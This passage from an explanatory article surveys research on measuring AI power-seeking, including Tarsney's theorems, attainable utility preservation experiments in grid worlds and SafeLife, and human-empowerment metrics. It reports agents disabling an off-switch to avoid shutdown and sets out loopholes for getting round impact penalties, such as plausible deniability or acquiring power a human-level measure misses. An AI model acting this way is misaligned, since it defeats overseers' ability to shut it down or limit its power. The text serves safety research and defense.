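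If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, such an agent is almost certain to choose that position and will accept some risk to reach it. Survival usually counts as a gain in power, since a living agent could do nothing and get roughly the same result as a dead one. Tarsney admits that these results are mathematically elementary and that real choices rarely meet their conditions, because almost every action closes something off. He denies that the results are tautologies.

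A looser definition, which allows relabelling of outcomes, applies more often but predicts less. Suppose going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first option under down is the up lottery with A and B swapped, and down also has a second option, so it gives more power in this sense. But everyone who prefers A to B goes up and everyone who prefers B to A goes down, so the two directions are equally likely.

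Tarsney's approach is closer to the talk than POWER is in one respect, because his agents evaluate actions with the information they have. Buying a lottery ticket therefore gives them only a tiny chance of winning. Free information can never shrink their range of lotteries and will often widen it, and Tarsney counts improvements in an agent's thinking as gaining information. He still assumes that agents choose perfectly among the options in their tree, so his approach is not a theory of limited reasoning.

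Even so, Tarsney found that no such measure of power can rank all of an agent's options without information about its goals. He expects the idea to predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with that much power could bring about almost any outcome, so its options would include nearly everything the alternatives offer.

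## Experiments with attainable utility preservation and other measures of power

The first experiments came before most of the theorems. In 2019 Turner had a method that kept AI agents from doing needless damage in small test worlds but, as he told AXRP, no formal explanation of why it worked. He wrote the paper on optimal policies to find one.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) addresses the problem that designers can say what a robot should do much more easily than they can list everything it shouldn't break. A factory robot rewarded only for making widgets has no incentive to avoid breaking a machine in its way, and correcting the reward afterwards doesn't repair the machine. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed penalising the robot for changing its ability to pursue other, randomly generated goals. They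 hoped that this would also preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

### How the penalty works

The agent has an assigned reward function $R$ and some auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. For each auxiliary function, the Q-value $Q_i(s,a)$ is the discounted total the agent could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did as well as possible by $R_i$. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. AUP replaces the assigned reward with

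$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. Dividing by the total in the denominator stops the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals whose values are 10 and 6 if it does nothing, and $\lambda$ is 0.67. Pushing a box into a corner would lower these values to 7 and 5, a total change of 4, so the penalty is 0.67 × 4/16, or about 0.17. Stepping around the box would instead change the values to 9.9 and 6.1, for a penalty of about 0.008, one twentieth of the penalty for the push.

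The penalty counts both gains and losses without letting them cancel, so it isn't quite a penalty on changes in power. If one auxiliary value rises by 3 and another falls by 3, the average stays the same but the penalty counts a change of 6. In his post *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner noted that the expected penalty is always at least as large as the expected change in power.

In theory, the Q-values are those of a perfect agent, but in the experiments the agent had to learn them by trial and error. If it never found a way to get the box out of the corner, its Q-values didn't reflect that opportunity. The penalty therefore depended on the opportunities this particular learner had found, which is close to what Turner later recommended in the talk. But he and his co-authors used the learned values to approximate the optimal ones, not to define power. Learned values can also be wrong,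 whereas suboptimal POWER uses the reward that the agent would in fact collect.

### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) on five small grids. The agent could move in four directions or stay still, for at most 20 steps. In four of the grids, it got a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. The experimenters subtracted 2 from its score for a specific side effect, but the agent never saw this deduction. They used 30 random auxiliary goals by default, though five were enough.

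In the first grid, the shortest route irreversibly pushes a box into a corner. In the second, it runs into a pacing person. In the third, the agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch, and the best outcome is that it leaves the switch alone and misses the goal. The fourth rewards the agent for keeping a vase from reaching the end of a conveyor belt, and tests whether it then puts the vase back. In the last, the agent shouldn't interfere with a belt that carries an object to a person. The object is a pallet in the paper and sushi in *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*.

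An ordinary learning agent pushed the box, hit the person and disabled the switch. The full version of AUP got the best outcome in all five grids. Relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises losing access to states, failed in the grids with the switch and the vase.

Altered versions of AUP show which details matter. One compared each outcome with the starting state rather than with doing nothing, and it stopped the belt because the normal movement of the load counted as a change. Another compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted. It saved the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. A version that penalised only losses of ability disabled the off-switch, since staying on increases the agent's abilities. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary from DeepMind's safety researchers, also reports this last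 failure but warns that penalising gains can hinder useful changes.

The basic learning version of AUP, which had no model of the world to plan with, also disabled the switch. With an auxiliary goal that gives 1 for every step the agent stays on and a discount rate of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250, and waiting one step is worth 249 because the agent could still disable it on the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore very small. The same problem lay behind Rob Miles's question about an AI that already has a plan for leaving its box. The full version avoids the problem by looking nine steps ahead and comparing "disable the switch, then wait" with "just wait". An agent that just waits is off by then, so the difference is large.

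Daniel Filan raised another difficulty on AXRP, with an example from a paper by Victoria Krakovna. An agent opens a door on its way out, and the wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door. Since AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, it penalises closing the door. Turner wanted this comparison to let people react to what the agent did, but he acknowledged that it doesn't distinguish a person's correction from the effects of the wind.

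### SafeLife

The grids had only dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent gets reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells, but none for leaving the green patterns alone. Its side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. A perfect score is zero, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

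Learning values for goals that reward every state at random would have taken far too long here. Instead, the researchers collected the agent's observations as it moved at random for 100,000 steps, then trained a network to compress each observation into a single number. This number was the reward for the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue that goal and another 3.9 million learning the assigned task with the penalty.

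The main comparison was with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty. The researchers also tried a simple penalty on any change to the starting cells.

| Task | Side effects of AUP, relative to PPO | Reward of AUP, relative to PPO | Simple penalty on any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
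| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP reduced side effects in every task, though not always by much, and the simple penalty reduced them more in two tasks. AUP had the clearest advantage where the world kept changing on its own. One random auxiliary goal was enough, perhaps because wrecking a pattern makes many different goals harder to achieve. But the results were poor with four or eight auxiliary goals, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why. The agent stopped moving when the penalty was too strong. In the main comparison, they tested each agent on the same levels it had trained on. When they gave the agent a new level every time, side effects increased, although AUP still caused fewer than PPO.

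These are early results with weak agents, and they concern breaking things much more than taking control. In SafeLife, an agent can't deceive people or build another agent. Turner thought that a very capable agent could get around random auxiliary goals by building a device to keep its ability to achieve them constant while the agent gained power in other ways. In a note from June 2021, he added that AUP would probably have trouble with effects far from the agent, such as on the other side of the world, because these may not change the agent's auxiliary values at all.

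### Whose opportunities should count?

The formulas were based on a simpler idea, that an AI should pursue its goal without gaining power. Earlier in 2020, before the talk, a critic commented that this idea would place no limit on a perfect agent, because an agent with perfect beliefs about a world without chance would never find that its power had changed. Turner replied that power in the intuitive sense has to do with "easily exploitable opportunities", meaning those that a roughly human-level mind could notice and use. On that view, an agent that makes a fortune becomes more powerful even if it always knew it would make one.

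The critic replied that an instruction to avoid intuitive gains in power may be no better specified than "be nice" or "do what I mean", which would also solve the problem if anyone could make them precise. The critic granted that there was more hope of defining power without mentioning people. But the first objection then applies again, because the definition no longer specifies whose opportunities count. That objection is slightly too strong, since a perfect agent can still lose power, but it holds for gains. Turner later clarified that he was defending only the idea, and that the idea should make people only slightly more confident in any actual formula for superintelligent AI.

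Measuring power by what a human-level mind could do in the AI's position also creates a safety problem. Suppose an AI buys a harmless-looking chemical that only it knows how to turn into a weapon. A human-level mind could do nothing with the chemical, so by this standard the AI has gained no power. The standard fits what people mean by power, but it leaves out the gains that a more intelligent system is best able to make.

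In a comment on the published version of TurnTrout's talk, a reader suggested penalising each action according to the agent's own expectation of how well it would then achieve many different goals, if given them. If a button grants unlimited power, an agent that takes one step towards it can expect to take the rest, so even the first step carries a large penalty. The reader also found a loophole that amounts to plausible deniability. If that step is also on the way to the agent's assigned goal, the agent may predict that the penalty will later keep it from pressing the button, which makes the step look harmless.

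Another critic, discussing a version of AUP that replaces the random goals with the agent's own assigned goal, questioned whether limiting power was enough. An AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory might let one escape and kill most of humanity without becoming any better at designing viruses. This version of AUP would penalise the AI for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic. The example also counts against Turner's conjecture that catastrophes from unaligned goals come from power-seeking, although he had allowed for some accidents.

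In September 2021 Turner still saw practical uses for AUP, such as robots that don't break things, but he was less hopeful that it could make very advanced AI safe. Even if developers could reliably limit an AI's impact, he told AXRP, competing firms would each be tempted to raise the limit a little further, and one of them might raise it too far. AUP also did not ensure that a trained system would pursue the goal its designers specified. In his 2022 dissertation, Turner wrote that he had no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

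*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty weight $\lambda$ while the system is running, which gives a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes happen in the long run. It also allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values, so the penalty no longer has to measure power. Firms still face pressure to accept a higher rate of bad outcomes.

### Measuring power with and without a perfect agent

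Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and colleagues computed POWER directly in simulated grids. On a three-by-three grid, an agent that cares only about its next step can choose among three squares from a corner and five from the centre, counting the one it is on. With random rewards between 0 and 1, its POWER is 3/4 in the corner and 5/6 in the centre. In a maze, short-sighted agents had the most POWER at any junction and the least at dead ends. For farsighted agents, POWER was concentrated in a few squares near the middle of the maze. In simulations with two agents, Harris found that the agents tended to compete over useful positions even when their final goals didn't conflict.

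These simulations assume perfect agents, because Harris computed the best policy for every reward function he sampled. A reader asked whether babies would then have more power than adults, since every decision in a finite life rules out some options. That may well be true for a perfect agent in a baby's position. But an actual baby can do almost nothing with those options, and power relative to an algorithm accounts for this.

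Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, doesn't use goals. It measures how much an agent's choice of action can determine what happens next, in bits:

$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(a;s')$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the action $a$ and the resulting state $s'$, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. Suppose the traveller at the fork can't work out the code for the station gate, and each complete plan, including keypresses, counts as one action. The possible results are the village and the three cities, so empowerment is 2 bits, however few of the plans contain the right code. Empowerment therefore has the same problem as average optimal value, even though its definition doesn't involve an optimal agent. Turner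 also objected that empowerment can change abruptly with the number of steps over which it is measured.

Some researchers have built AI assistants that try to increase a user's empowerment, so that they can help without guessing what the user wants. But *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) showed that helping one person in this way can reduce a bystander's control over what happens.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that doesn't assume a perfect agent. A goal is a set of states that a person might want to reach. For each possible goal $g$, the AI uses a model of human behaviour to estimate the probability $V(s,g)$ that the person would reach it from state $s$ if they had that goal. The person's power is then

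$$W(s)=\log_2\sum_g V(s,g)^2$$

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while one who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has 0 bits. If the traveller's possible goals are the four final places, a perfect traveller has 2 bits, while a human traveller, who ends up in the village whatever the goal, has 0.

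In this model, people act partly from habit and partly by choosing better actions more often than worse ones, and they may be wrong about what others will do. The measure is close to the one in Turner's talk because it keeps the person fixed and varies the goal. But while AUP limits changes in the AI's own abilities, Heitzig and Potham want the AI to increase the power of the people around it. Filan had pressed Turner on this point, since breaking a vase matters because people lose the vase. Turner replied that it was hard to specify what actions a human has available.

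The model isn't meant to be fully realistic. It assumes that people expect the AI to take the worst action its commitments allow, which gives the AI a reason to make useful commitments, such as labelling its buttons correctly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) drops this assumption and accepts any model of how people behave when they have a given goal. It also combines people's power in a way that favours those with the least. The paper is theoretical and leaves tests to a companion paper.

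Both versions rely on the behaviour model to determine which plans a person can find, so their accuracy depends on the model's. If the model wrongly predicts that people would never find a certain way of stopping the AI, the AI could remove that option without reducing measured human power.
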